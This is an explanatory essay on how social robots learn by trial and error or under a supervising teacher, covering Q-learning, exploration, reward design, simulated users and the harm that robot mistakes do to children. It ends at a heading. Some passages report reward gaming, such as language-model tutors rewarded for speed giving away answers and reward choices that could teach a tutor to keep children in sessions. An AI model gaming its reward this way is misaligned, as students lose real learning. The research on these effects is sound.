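# Trial-and-error robot learning around people, and learning from a supervising teacher instead

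## What does a robot do when it learns by trial and error, and what does a teacher change?

Robots that tutor children, assist in therapy or work beside people have to adjust to reactions that programmers cannot fully list in advance. A robot can do this through reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions, receives a numerical score called a reward, and shifts toward the actions that score well. It can also learn from a teacher, a person who supervises it, shows it what to do and stops it when it is about to do something wrong. Engineers often combine the two methods. A robot that learns by trial and error around people exposes them to its mistakes while it is learning, whereas a teacher can intervene before a mistake affects them.

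### A robot tutor and a food web

Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues, in *Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance*, describe a robot tutor that makes a good running example. A child aged eight to ten and a small humanoid robot sit on either side of a large touchscreen, which shows ten animals and their food. Each animal loses energy over time and dies unless the child drags it to something it eats. The child tries to keep the animals alive as long as possible, and learns along the way that frogs eat flies and snakes eat birds. The robot can help by praising the child, pointing at an animal or sliding the mouse a little closer to the wheat. This robot learned from a teacher, but the game shows equally well what trial and error would involve.

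The robot's program bases its decisions on the state, a list of 210 numbers between 0 and 1, including each animal's energy, the distances between items on the screen and the time since the child last touched something. An action is one thing the robot can do next. This robot has 655 actions of seven types: drawing attention to an item, moving an animal close to another item, moving it away, moving it all the way there, congratulating, encouraging, and reminding the child of the rules. A policy is the rule that picks an action in each state.

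The designer chooses the reward, and this choice matters because the robot learns only to increase its score. For example, a designer might give the tutor one point whenever the child feeds an animal something new. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (Akalin and Loutfi, 2020) sorts the rewards used for social robots into three groups: feedback from a person, the robot's internal condition, and how well the robot or the person performs the task.

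Mathematicians describe this arrangement as a Markov decision process, which consists of the states, the actions, the probability that a given action leads from one state to another, the reward for each such step, and a discount factor that sets the weight of later rewards. "Markov" means that the current state is assumed to contain everything from the past that affects what happens next. This assumption holds in backgammon, but with a child who is getting tired of praise, it holds only to the extent that the 210 numbers reflect the tiredness.

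### Learning the value of an action

At the start the robot's program has no information about how the child will respond to anything. Q-learning, a method that Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, copes with this by keeping a running estimate, written Q(s, a), of the total reward the robot will collect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. After every action the program adjusts the estimate:

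Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward that followed the action, and s′ is the new state. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate for any action a′ available in that state. The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1; at 0, only the immediate reward counts. The expression in brackets is the error in the old estimate, judged by what just happened and what the program now predicts. The learning rate α (alpha), also between 0 and 1, sets how much of that error the program corrects in each update.

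Suppose α is 0.1, γ is 0.9, and the robot slides the mouse toward the wheat, an action whose estimate is still 0. The child feeds the mouse, so r is 1, and the best action in the new state has an estimate of 2. The bracket comes to 1 + 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 2.8, so the new estimate is 0.1 × 2.8 = 0.28. Moving the estimate only a tenth of the way is sensible because the child might have fed the mouse anyway, but it also means the robot must repeat the action many times before its estimate is reliable.

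The estimates provably settle on the correct values if the learning rate shrinks suitably over time and the robot keeps trying every action in every state. No robot can meet the second condition when the state is 210 continuous numbers. Practical systems still have to try actions, but they use a neural network or something like it to carry estimates over from one state to similar ones.

### Acting at random on purpose

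A robot that always takes the action with the highest estimate is exploiting what it has learned. But its early estimates are poor. If the robot tutor first encourages a child just as the child gives up, its estimate for encouragement drops, and it may never encourage anyone again. In a standard exercise with ten actions and noisy rewards, a learner that only exploits finds the best action in about a third of the problems. In the others, its early samples of the best action give low rewards, and it never returns to that action.

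So the robot also has to explore, which means trying actions to learn their effects rather than because they look best. The simplest method, epsilon-greedy choice, picks at random from all the actions with probability ε (epsilon) and otherwise picks the one with the highest estimate. At ε = 0.1, the tutor would act at random about one time in ten. It might congratulate a child who had just let an animal die, or drag a frog away from the fly it was about to eat. Akalin and Loutfi describe two refinements. Engineers can lower ε as the robot learns, or they can use Boltzmann exploration, which picks actions with higher estimates more often and has a "temperature" setting that controls how evenly the choices are spread. With either refinement, the robot still sometimes takes actions that it estimates to be worse.

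In a classroom example of this risk, a simulated walker crosses a grid beside a cliff, losing one point for each step and 100 points for a fall. Q-learning with ε = 0.1 finds the shortest route, right along the edge, but the walker keeps falling off because some of its steps are still random. Better estimates would not prevent these falls. Because the walker is simulated, a fall only lowers its score and sends it back to the start.

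Reinforcement learning had its famous early successes in games, where exploring took little but computing effort. Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues give the examples of backgammon in the 1990s and Go in 2016 in *Toward Supervised Reinforcement Learning with Partial States for Social HRI*. A program could lose as many games as it needed to, though it still relied on people's help. The backgammon program became superhuman only with carefully crafted descriptions of the board, and the 2016 Go program studied masters' games before it played against itself. A simulator gives a robot the same freedom to fail repeatedly and can run much faster than the real world. But in 2017 Senft and colleagues judged that no simulator of human interaction was accurate enough, so a social robot would have to learn with real people.

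### Where a person can step in

Someone shapes the learning before it starts by choosing the state, the actions and the reward. A person can also take part while the robot learns.

A demonstration is an action that the teacher chooses for the robot and that the program stores as an example. In a factory the teacher may take hold of the robot's arm and move it; in the food-web game she taps an action on a tablet. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a demonstration as a reference for the best behaviour, independent of any particular thing the robot has done. Because of that independence, demonstrations don't cover the situations that a clumsy robot gets into but competent people seldom do. Engineers met this problem in the 1980s when they trained a neural network to steer a van from recordings of human driving. The drivers stayed on the road, so the network had no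 examples of how to get back to it. In a well-known remedy called DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), the trained robot acts, the expert gives the right action for each state it reached, and the robot is trained again. This supplies the missing examples, but only after the robot has gone off course.

Many demonstrations for social robots come from a Wizard of Oz set-up, in which a hidden person operates a robot that seems to act by itself. The user, such as a child, patient or co-worker, therefore experiences only actions that a person chose. Researchers record the sessions and fit a policy to them afterwards. Senft and colleagues object that this separates teaching from learning. The resulting policy is fixed, and engineers have to do more work to update it. The operator also can't see during the session what the robot would have done without her.

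In interactive reinforcement learning, a person supplies rewards and sometimes hints. TAMER (Knox and Stone, 2009) builds a model of the teacher's scores and uses it where the environment offers no reward. Thomaz and Breazeal (2008) also let the teacher suggest what the robot should attend to or do next, which made learning faster and safer. A hint makes some actions more likely but rules none out. Scoring is easier for the teacher than demonstrating, because she can recognise a poor remark without having a better one ready. However, Akalin and Loutfi report that human teachers tend to give more reward than punishment, so her scores are an imperfect measure of the robot's behaviour. She also scores a remark only after the child has heard it, which is why Senft and colleagues expect a robot that learns from such feedback alone to perform poorly at the start, however good its teacher.

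A correction here means that the teacher cancels or replaces an action the robot has proposed or begun. Researchers often use the word more broadly. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a survey, separates corrective feedback, which tells the robot how to improve, from evaluative feedback, which tells it how well it did. This distinction is useful, but it doesn't specify when the feedback arrives. If a teacher reviews a finished movement and supplies a better one, the program can learn from an excellent example, but the feedback comes too late to protect anyone who was in the way of the original movement.

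Stepping in halfway through an action is better, at least with a robot arm. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), 60 people supervised a robot through 64 pick-and-place actions. When the robot started carrying a shape toward one hole, a participant could guide it to another before it arrived. The experimenters varied how easily people could read the robot's goal from its motion, because a person has to see where an arm is headed to redirect it in time. Speech allows much less of this, because a robot halfway through congratulating a child has already conveyed the congratulation.

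For a talking robot, then, the teacher has to judge an action before the robot carries it out. Senft and colleagues did this for their robot tutor with a method called SPARC (Supervised Progressively Autonomous Robot Competencies). The robot's next action appears on the teacher's tablet, and the robot carries it out after a short delay unless she cancels it. In their published log of one minute with the twenty-third child, the program proposed eight actions. The teacher confirmed two, told the robot to wait on four, and replaced two with actions of her own. She also had the robot congratulate the child once when no proposal was pending.

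In one of the replacements, the robot proposed congratulating the child at 20.6 seconds, just after the child had fed the bird to the snake. The eagle then fed on the bird too, and the bird died at 23.3 seconds. A tenth of a second later, the teacher rejected the praise and had the robot move the dragonfly toward the fly instead. Her reason is not recorded in the log. A teacher who could only score the robot's actions afterwards could not have stopped the praise. Later in the same minute, she rejected another congratulation and had the robot move the mouse toward the wheat. About six seconds after that, the child fed the mouse.

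Judging actions before the robot takes them also simplifies the calculation. The Q-learning update includes the γ term because a good action may bring a reward only later. A teacher who approves or cancels a proposed action has already considered where it is likely to lead, so Senft and colleagues let the program ignore later rewards and learn from her decision alone. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) cites work in which a robot also learns from silence, adjusting its estimates both when a person intervenes and when the person lets it carry on. Both the value of that silence as data and the protection of the child depend on whether the teacher is paying attention.

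When the teacher stops an action in advance, the robot loses the chance to observe the child's reaction and gets only the teacher's opinion of the action. If the teacher was wrong about how the child would have reacted, the robot's data will not show the mistake.

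## Why is trial and error so costly when the environment is a person?

A robot tutor that learns by trial and error takes up a child's time and subjects the child to its mistakes. This problem has several causes, some easier to work around than others.

### Learning that an action is bad

A robot without prior knowledge can't tell a bad action from a good one until it has tried it or something similar. A robot tutor that has dragged a frog away from a fly might not need to drag a snake away from a bird to learn that this is also bad, but it still has to take some bad actions to learn.

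Eder, Harper and Leonards (2014) argued in *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics* that factory robots learning new tasks beside their operators may violate safety requirements, because reinforcement learning requires undesirable actions as well as desirable ones. They considered this intolerable with people working close by. They also saw a problem with safety certification. Under the guidance that the International Organization for Standardization was then preparing for collaborative robots, experts would assess the finished task before the robot went to work, but a robot that is still learning has no finished task to assess.

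How much this matters depends on what the robot can do. *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues, 2025) studied a tutoring website run by the CK-12 Foundation, an American non-profit. For several months, whenever a student answered a question wrongly, the system picked at random from a set of hints, definitions and other aids, which for some questions included no help. Experts had written all the aids, so the worst a student could get was a useless hint or nothing, and few people would object to exploration of this kind.

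The food-web tutor is harder to make safe in the same way, because most of its 655 actions are right in some states and wrong in others. An engineer could delete an action that is always wrong, but whether praise is right depends on what the child has just done. A robot that has to learn this by itself will sometimes get it wrong in front of the child.

### No second try from the same point

When the simulated walker falls off the cliff, the program puts it back at the start, but nobody can undo misplaced praise once a child has heard it. According to Senft and colleagues, interactions between people and robots normally don't recover fully from errors, mainly because they depend on trust.

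The lack of a reset is a problem even when nothing goes wrong. To find out which of two actions is better, a learner would ideally try both from the same state. If the tutor gives a hint and the child solves the puzzle, the tutor can't find out what encouragement would have done at that moment. It can try encouragement afterwards, but the child has already had the hint. Schmucker and colleagues had a similar problem on the website. They counted only each student's first practice attempt at a topic, because on later attempts the student might remember the answers.

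The standard remedy is to assign actions at random across many people and compare the averages. This works, and Schmucker and colleagues used it to estimate the effect of each hint. But it requires many people because a person can't be reset. A backgammon program can return to one position a thousand times, whereas the tutor would need a thousand children who had each reached roughly the same situation.

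### Counting the trials

To illustrate how long exploration would take, suppose the food-web tutor makes a decision every 5 seconds and acts at random one time in ten (ε = 0.1). A 10-minute session has 120 decisions, so about 12 of them are random. If the random choices never repeated an action, trying all 655 once would take 655 / 12, or about 55 sessions.

Random choices can repeat, so trying all 655 actions at least once would take about 4,600 random choices on average, or more than 380 sessions at 12 per session. The robot could finish sooner, because it may also reach some untried actions through its other 108 decisions in each session. Even then, it would have tried many actions only once, in whatever state the child happened to be in.

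One trial of an action says very little. As a second illustration, suppose one prompt gets a child moving again 60% of the time and another does so 50% of the time. The number of trials of each prompt that an experimenter needs to tell them apart is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, so two equally good prompts would appear to differ only one time in twenty. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, the chance of detecting a difference if it exists. The terms in the second bracket measure how much the results vary by chance. The formula assumes that the trials are independent, but repeated trials on the same child are not, so the number of trials needed is probably higher.

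The real gap may be smaller than ten percentage points. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) reports that in classroom tests of tutoring policies, groups are usually modest in size, students start with very different knowledge, and the differences between policies are small. If the prompts worked 55% and 50% of the time, the experimenter would need about 1,560 trials of each.

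If we combine the two illustrations, 385 random trials of each of the 655 actions would take around 21,000 sessions. A good learning program would need far fewer, because it can drop actions that do badly early on, share data between similar actions, and act on a choice that is probably right without waiting for statistical significance. But the 21,000 figure doesn't account for the state at all. A prompt that helps a stuck child may annoy one who is doing well, so the robot would have to try it on both.

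Experience with online tutoring suggests that sample size limits what a program can learn by trial and error on people. Schmucker and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Prihar and colleagues (2022), in which a learning program chose hints for 2,923 questions. It had an average of 6.5 samples for each hint and did only slightly better than random choice, which Prihar and colleagues attributed to the small samples. Schmucker and colleagues kept only questions with at least 100 samples for every action. With data from a million students, they could evaluate about 43,000 actions, and the policy they learned improved results significantly in a live test covering 166,000 practice sessions. Learning by trial on people can therefore work, but a robot that sits with one child at a time collects samples much more slowly than a website that can run thousands of trials at once.

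### People differ, and they change

A smaller set of actions doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Ruan, Nie and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Tutor Better Supported Lower Performers in a Math Task*, built an on-screen tutor with only four actions: a direct hint, a guiding question, encouragement and a smiley face. Its state had eight numbers, including the child's grade, test score and anxiety about mathematics. The program could learn a policy within a couple of hundred simulated students. With real children, it had still not settled on a policy by the end of the study, after 28 updates based on about ten children each.

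Ruan and colleagues suggest several reasons. Each update was noisy because it averaged over only ten children. If several of them already knew the material, their scores could hardly rise whatever the tutor did. The researchers also added new sources of recruits during the study, which probably changed the mix of children, so a policy could look good with one group and bad with the next for reasons unrelated to its quality. Even so, the tutor's least helpful action was a smiley, so an unsettled policy could do little damage. Throughout the training, the tutored children did at least as well on average as a control group.

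Differences between people could cause a deeper problem if the best action for one child were the wrong one for another. Schmucker and colleagues found hints that helped some students much more than others, but the differences were often too small for a personalised policy to beat giving everyone the hint that worked best on average. In this setting, the variety among students mostly made the measurements noisier, but this may not be true of physical contact. Eder and colleagues point out that the effect of a collision depends on the person and the body part hit, so a safe speed for one worker may be unsafe for another. They suggest that a robot might need a calibration phase with each new operator.

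People also change because of what the robot does. Schmucker and colleagues' method assumes that the results of a hint follow a fixed pattern over time. This is reasonable when a student sees the hint once and moves on, but less so when a robot spends several weeks with the same child. Praise that worked on Monday may bore the child by Friday, partly because the robot learned that praise works and kept using it. The robot's average then includes earlier results that no longer reflect how the child reacts.

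### What to score

All these calculations assume that someone can tell whether a trial succeeded. In a game, the rules define success, but Senft and colleagues argued in 2017 that social interaction has no clear reward function. Designers who have tried to write one have had to use substitutes.

The designers of the CK-12 website wanted to promote knowledge and engagement, but a program can observe neither. With their help, Schmucker and colleagues built a reward from things the program could record. It was a weighted sum of whether the student got the question right on the second attempt (0.4) and an estimate of the student's ability from the whole session (0.6). The choice of reward mattered because the hint that helped most on the second attempt was not always the one that helped most on later questions. Ability was the more important goal but also the noisier measure. For many questions,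 the learning program got a higher combined score when it optimized only for the second attempt.

Ruan and colleagues gave their tutoring program a point for each test item on which the child improved and 0.1 whenever the child marked a reply as helpful. They subtracted 0.013 for each hint and 8 if the child quit. The test had eight items, so the penalty for quitting equalled the largest possible reward for improvement. The size of that penalty reflects a judgement about what matters, and another researcher could easily have chosen a different number. A heavy penalty for quitting could also teach a tutor to keep a child in the session who would be better off stopping. Most of the reward arrived only after the final test, so the program had to work out which of its many replies had earned it.

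A reward that is easy to record can also be wrong. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people played customers who asked an AI agent to change a flight or return a purchase. An automatic check scored each conversation by whether the company's database ended up in the expected state. The participants considered 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successes, and a third of those that passed to be failures or only partial successes. Later audits found faults in some of the tasks, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a program that learned from this check would often be rewarded or penalized wrongly.

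Tutoring has a well-known example of this. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a survey of tutors based on large language models, describes work in which rewarding a tutor for getting problems solved quickly made it more likely to give away the answer. The student then answers correctly but may have learned nothing.

### Practising on simulated people

If the robot could practise on simulated people, most of these problems would disappear. Bad advice to a simulated child harms no one, and the simulation can be reset to any earlier moment and run thousands of times an hour. The robot would still need a sensible reward.

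*Pathology-Informed Personalized Exoskeleton Assistance for Post-Stroke Gait Rehabilitation via Simulation-to-Real Reinforcement Learning* describes a method in which a program for a walking aid learns first from simulated patients, then adjusts to real ones using a small number of clinical samples. The simulator can start from the mechanics of the human body, which are fairly well understood. We have no comparable equations for how a person behaves, such as how an eight-year-old reacts to a second reminder of the rules.

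Senft and colleagues object that simulators fail to capture how complex and unpredictable human behaviour is. A simulator is also useful for exploration only if it responds correctly to actions the robot has yet to learn about, and recordings of people contain only their responses to things somebody did. To find out how children react to an unfamiliar action, someone has to try it on children, which is the step the simulator was meant to replace. A simulator can sometimes predict the reaction by analogy with similar actions, but how well this works has to be tested.

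Language models have made simulating people much more attractive because they can play a pupil or a customer in fluent prose, but fluency is a poor test of whether they behave like real people. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated pupils with real ones in online mathematics tutoring for middle-school students. The researchers gave a model the conversation up to a certain point and compared its next message with what the pupil had written. Where the pupil had made an error, GPT-4.1, simply told to act like a student, made the same error about 2% of the time. Smaller models trained on real dialogues did so between 5 and 8% of the time. When GPT-4.1 was given a summary of how the pupil had behaved in that same conversation, its figure rose to 19%.

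No simulator could reach 100% on this test, because the same child might make a different slip on another day. The trained models also came much closer to real pupils in the kinds of things they said and how briefly they said them. But none of the models adapted well to individual pupils, some of whom wrote at length while others sounded helpless throughout. A tutor that practised on these models would get little experience of the children who most need something different.

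Simulated users also tend to be too easy to serve. Zhou and colleagues ran the same airline and shopping tasks with human customers and with 31 language-model simulators. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with the humans and up to 77.8% with the simulators, which were politer, gave all their details at the start, and seldom got annoyed when the agent made a mistake. When the researchers told one simulator how real customers behave, some of its habits became more lifelike, but it resembled people less overall. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also reports a large gap between real users and 24 simulators in coding and writing tasks, and takes a first step toward closing it by combining simulators with complementary behaviour.

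The most important question for a learning robot is whether the skills it gains in simulation still work with people. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this with chat assistants in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They used reinforcement learning to train several copies of one general-purpose assistant, changing only the simulated user that each copy practised on. One simulator was a language model instructed to play a user. Another was the same model after further training on what real users had typed to chatbots. Then 283 people wrote blog posts, stories or personal statements with two assistants side by side and chose the reply they preferred at each turn.

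Practice with the role-playing model raised the assistant's score with that same model from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. Real people showed no detectable preference for the trained assistant, choosing it over the original 50.6% of the time. The assistant that had practised on the simulator built from real users' messages won 58.1% of its comparisons with the original. These results are good evidence that simulated practice can transfer to real people, but that a rising score in simulation doesn't show that it has. The gain was modest and depended on a large collection of real conversations. A team with a new kind of robot would have to gather such a collection from people. Suh and colleagues add that a simulator has to stay realistic as the assistant's behaviour changes during training, which is again the problem of unfamiliar actions.

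In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) tested programs that gradually learn a person's preferred writing style over repeated interactions, first with 30 people and then with GPT-4o in their place. GPT-4o's writing and judgements showed signs of bias and a lack of depth that kept it from simulating people accurately. Gröner and Chiou present this as a single case, not as a general conclusion about simulated participants.

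There is little direct evidence for pupils. Of the 88 studies of language-model tutors that Adak and colleagues examined, 14 used simulated students and 10 measured learning in real people. They warn that common faults in simulated students, such as pretending to be confused or revealing the answer, make the tutor look better than it is. They also say that a simulator should pass a test of how the learner changes after different tutor actions, which is a much stricter standard than sounding like a child. *StudentSim* (2026) trains simulators on individual learners' records, but does not establish how closely the simulated responses to guidance match those of the actual students, which it leaves to controlled studies with real students.

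Stronger language models are now available and may do better than the ones in these experiments, but Zhou and colleagues found that outside the GPT family, more capable models were not reliably more lifelike users. The experiments also used typed text, while a robot tutor has to deal with a child who looks away, fidgets or laughs. Simulated people are already useful for rejecting bad policies and choosing settings before a robot meets anyone. They can reduce the number of trials on real people, but nobody has shown that they can replace those trials.

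### Three requirements for a robot that learns around people

In 2019 Senft and colleagues turned these difficulties into three requirements. The robot's behaviour has to be socially and physically acceptable, though not necessarily perfect, from the first moment of learning onward. The robot has to learn quickly, because data from people are slow and expensive to collect. And people who are not engineers have to be able to teach it as part of their normal work.

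Plain reinforcement learning starts without knowledge and explores at random, so it does not meet the requirement of acceptable behaviour unless every available action is acceptable in every state. The CK-12 hints came close to meeting this condition, but the food-web tutor's actions do not. Plain reinforcement learning also learns too slowly for a robot that meets a few dozen or even a few hundred people. A website with a million students can tolerate slow learning, but the method is no faster there. Senft and colleagues reach the same conclusion on both points.

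They don't say whether reinforcement learning fails the requirement that non-engineers can use it, and the answer here is less clear-cut. Once the program is running, it needs no effort from a teacher. Educators with no background in machine learning used a simple online form to write the hints for the tutor that Ruan and colleagues built. But researchers chose the eight numbers in the state and the weights in the reward, and those choices determined what the tutor would learn.

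A professional may not be able to make such choices even with help. *LEADOR* (Winkle, Senft and Lemaignan, 2021), which presents a method for designing social robots with their future users, describes an earlier study of therapists. Much of what the therapists did was intuitive and depended on the client and the moment, so the researchers had difficulty extracting clear rules from it. Such a therapist would need an engineer to turn her judgement into a reward, but she couldn't fully explain that judgement to the engineer.

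## What can a wrong action do to a user or a child?

How strictly a robot must avoid wrong actions from the start of learning depends on what those actions can do. They can injure, distress or annoy people, make a lesson or therapy less useful, or change how much people trust the robot. Researchers have studied all of these effects, but mostly with robots that followed a fixed program or a hidden operator's commands. Their experiments give some idea of how much damage a mistake does, but not of how often a learning robot would make one.

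### Collisions and falls

Paez-Granados and Billard (2022), in *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, drove a wheeled robot into two crash-test dummies, a 15 kg one the size of a child of three to five and one the size of an average American man. The robot weighed 60 kg by itself, about as much as a commercial delivery or cleaning robot, and 133 kg with a dummy rider.

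At 3.1 metres per second, about the pace of a slow run, a blow to the child's chest from the robot alone carried a 32% risk of serious injury. With the rider, the risk was 51%, and a blow to the head carried a 14% risk. The adult, hit on the lower leg, had a 33% risk of a broken shin. At 1.5 metres per second or less, the impact posed no significant risk of serious injury to the child's head or chest, although the dummy could not reveal internal brain injuries. The adult's risk of a broken shin was still 15% at 1.5 metres per second and 8% at 1 metre per second.

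In 7 of 14 trials, the child dummy fell and hit its head on the ground hard enough to make a serious injury more likely than not. The speed of the collision made little difference. Dummies can't step back or put out a hand, so these figures measure the risk of injury if a child falls, not how likely a fall is. The chest figures are also uncertain because there is little injury data for young children.

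These results mean that the speed of a robot's exploratory movement can matter more than whether the movement was a sensible choice. Paez-Granados and Billard estimated with a computer model that the risk of a skull fracture in children aged 3 to 12 stays below 5% if the robot and child collide at less than about 1.4 metres per second. A rubber cover reduced the head's peak acceleration by up to 82%. Engineers can limit the robot's speed and add a cover before it starts learning. The small food-web tutor is very unlikely to injure anyone, but its mistakes could cause other kinds of harm.

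### Feeling unsafe without being hit

A robot that never touches anyone can still make people uneasy. In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) asked people to sort crates in a virtual-reality workshop while a humanoid robot delivered the crates and took them away. The humanoid's path crossed those of two other robots. A safety stop prevented collisions by halting the humanoid whenever it came within a metre of anyone.

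The participants gave a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down to indicate whether the robot had kept enough distance from others. The researchers recruited 48 people at their own institute's two sites in Germany and excluded four who gave no feedback. Of the remaining 44 participants, 23 could open the question whenever they liked. The other 21 had to answer it after every third crate the robot took to the conveyor belt. Afterwards, everyone filled in a questionnaire about how safe they had felt.

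People who were prompted gave more answers than those who answered on their own initiative (9.2 on average against 5.2), and a larger share of their answers were positive (93% against 78%). But the unprompted answers better reflected how safe people had felt. The groups differed in how closely answers matched felt safety by 1.0 on the statistical model's scale, with a 95% credible interval from 0.13 to 1.9, so the effect is probably real but could be anything from slight to large.

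Coroiu and colleagues suggest that some people formed a bad impression of the robot's safety that the scheduled questions missed. The question appeared just as the robot completed a delivery, which may have encouraged a positive answer. People may also have taken it literally, since the safety stop always kept the distance technically sufficient. The researchers do not report how many people felt unsafe, and a headset is a limited test of how people react to a heavy machine. Still, if a robot uses ratings as rewards and asks for them at convenient moments, it may collect mostly positive ratings from someone who is nervous around it, and would then learn to carry on as before. Designers can easily overlook this problem, as only one of the 20 earlier studies that Coroiu and colleagues reviewed had measured perceived safety.

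### Breakdowns in a classroom

The closest evidence on how children react to a robotic tutor's mistakes comes from Serholt (2018), *Breakdowns in children's interactions with a robotic tutor*, a study of a robot used in a Swedish elementary school for three and a half months. Children used it alone for a map-reading task and in pairs for a game about sustainability. Serholt's doctoral thesis, *Child–Robot Interaction in Education* (2017), gives further details. In over 14 hours of video of six pupils, Serholt found 41 breakdowns, or a little under three per hour, in which a child became upset, stopped working, did something else or asked the researcher for help.

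Some breakdowns followed mistakes that an exploring tutor might make. The robot pointed in the wrong direction, repeated the same hint over and over, or questioned a child's actions, which made the child begin to doubt them. Children alone with the robot got frustrated or turned to the researcher. Children in pairs helped each other and tended to make fun of the robot. Other breakdowns began with the robot's introduction. When children misunderstood the task and the robot failed to notice, some shrugged and pointed at the task, while others withdrew or became distressed. There were also technical faults. For example, when a touchscreen did not register correct answers, the robot offered more help to children who had already solved the problem.

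Serholt concluded that the sessions could not have taken place without a researcher in the room. Most breakdowns occurred because the children expected an intelligent partner and the robot didn't act like one. This is good evidence that ordinary tutoring mistakes can upset children, but it doesn't show how often they do. Serholt picked out moments when a child was visibly in trouble, so the count would leave out any wrong hints that the children ignored. The study also had no comparison group, such as children doing the same tasks without a robot. In separate discussion groups, teachers worried that years of contact with robots could do irreversible emotional damage, which a study of six pupils over a few months can't confirm or rule out.

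Adults dislike robots' mistakes too, even when the robot is polite. *Politeness cannot make up for robots' errors* (Kumar, Itzhak and colleagues, 2026) tested a mobile robot and a robot arm with 59 engineering-trained adults in their twenties. The polite version of each robot greeted people and gave them choices, while the strict version did neither. With both robots, people preferred a strict robot that did the task correctly to a polite one that made mistakes. Other users might be more forgiving, but designers should not count on a friendly manner to make trial-and-error learning tolerable.

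### Why predictability matters in autism therapy

Some autistic children find social situations stressful because they can't tell what other people will do next. *Sequencing Matters* (Baraka, Couto and colleagues, 2022) gives this as a reason for using robots in therapy, since a robot can behave more predictably than a person. A robot that explores by trial and error is less predictable, so it loses some of that advantage. Baraka and colleagues also warn that autistic children are often extremely sensitive to details, and that a single wrong step could make a child unwilling to interact with the robot again. They did not test this claim, but several of their pilot sessions failed because they had not introduced the robot carefully enough.

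One study compared planned robot behaviour with random behaviour. At a Portuguese hospital, a small humanoid robot told a story to 11 autistic children aged two to seven, and from time to time tried to get the child to look at a screen or back at the robot. It had four prompts for each task, ranging from subtle to explicit. For the screen, the subtlest was a glance and a few words, and the most explicit added pointing and a video with sound. In therapy mode, the robot started with the level that had worked for that child in an earlier phase, tried it twice, and then moved up a level if necessary. In explore mode, it chose prompts at random.

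The random robot did no worse. Children responded within four prompts 93% of the time in explore mode and 86% in therapy mode. They needed an average of 1.6 prompts in explore mode and 2.0 in therapy mode. With so few children, these differences could easily be due to chance. Baraka and colleagues suggest that the variety may have helped hold the children's attention.

This does not show that exploration is safe in autism therapy. All the prompts were adapted from a standard diagnostic procedure, so the robot had no very bad action to choose. The researchers had also asked the children's therapist about anything that might make a child unsuitable, such as a fear of robots. The children most likely to react badly may therefore not have taken part.

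Therapists care more about the child learning to respond to subtler cues than about getting a quick response. The prompts that worked in explore mode were somewhat more explicit on average. A program rewarded for quick responses could use the most explicit prompt every time, much as tutors rewarded for speed gave away the answers. A session of 15 to 20 minutes is too short to show whether this would slow a child's progress.

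Knowing how a child responds to people may not help the robot avoid mistakes. In similar tasks, the children needed more explicit prompts from the robot than from a person, and their results with the robot did not correlate significantly with their results with a person. A moderate correlation could easily go undetected in a sample of 11, but the finding suggests that a robot would have to learn at least partly from its own sessions with each child.

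### When a pleasant lesson teaches less

*The Robot Who Tried Too Hard* (Kennedy, Baxter and Belpaeme, 2015) reports an experiment in which a robot tutor with bad social skills seemed to teach well. Two versions of a robot taught prime numbers to children aged seven and eight. The social version looked at the child, used the child's name, gestured at suitable moments and gave extra practice on the divisions the child found difficult. The asocial version taught the same lesson but looked away from the child, repeated a few stock phrases and gestured at the wrong time, for example by waving hello halfway through a sentence.

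On a 12-question test, the average score of the 11 children with the asocial robot rose from 6.3 to 8.5, a statistically significant gain. The average rose from 5.8 to 7.2 for the 12 children with the social robot and from 5.9 to 7.4 for the 11 who had the lesson from a screen with no robot, but neither gain was statistically significant.

This experiment is weak evidence that social behaviour can harm learning, though people often cite it for that claim. Kennedy and colleagues tested whether each group had improved, but not whether one robot's pupils had improved more than the other's. In a rough check using the published figures, the asocial group gained about 0.85 points more, with a standard error of about 1.2, so a gap of this size could easily arise by chance. Kennedy later concluded, in *The Impact of Robot Tutor Social Behaviour on Children* (2017), that learning generally tends to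 increase when a robot tutor uses more social cues, but that the cues have to fit together.

The experiment shows that children can learn from a robot whose gestures are badly timed. It also suggests how appealing behaviour could distract children from the lesson. During the lesson on prime numbers, children looked at the social robot for 27 seconds per minute and at the asocial one for 17, although the examples were on the screen. A program that used attention to the robot as a sign of a good lesson would have scored the social robot higher.

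Correct help can also reduce learning. In *Child-Robot Collaborative Problem-Solving and the Importance of Child's Voluntary Interaction* (Charisi, Gomez and colleagues, 2020), 20 children practised the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A robot suggested the best next move to half of the children at every turn, and to the other half only when they asked.

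While the robot was there, the children who got constant help made fewer unnecessary moves than those who decided for themselves when to ask for it. In a final session without the robot, they made significantly more. If this result holds up, a robot rewarded for how well children do during the lesson would learn to interrupt them constantly.

However, the result needs replication. Six of the ten children who could ask for help had not completed the first session, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The children also chose how many disks to attempt. On the six-disk puzzle, the children who had asked for help did worse in the final session, though this comparison is based on only six attempts.

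### Too little trust and too much

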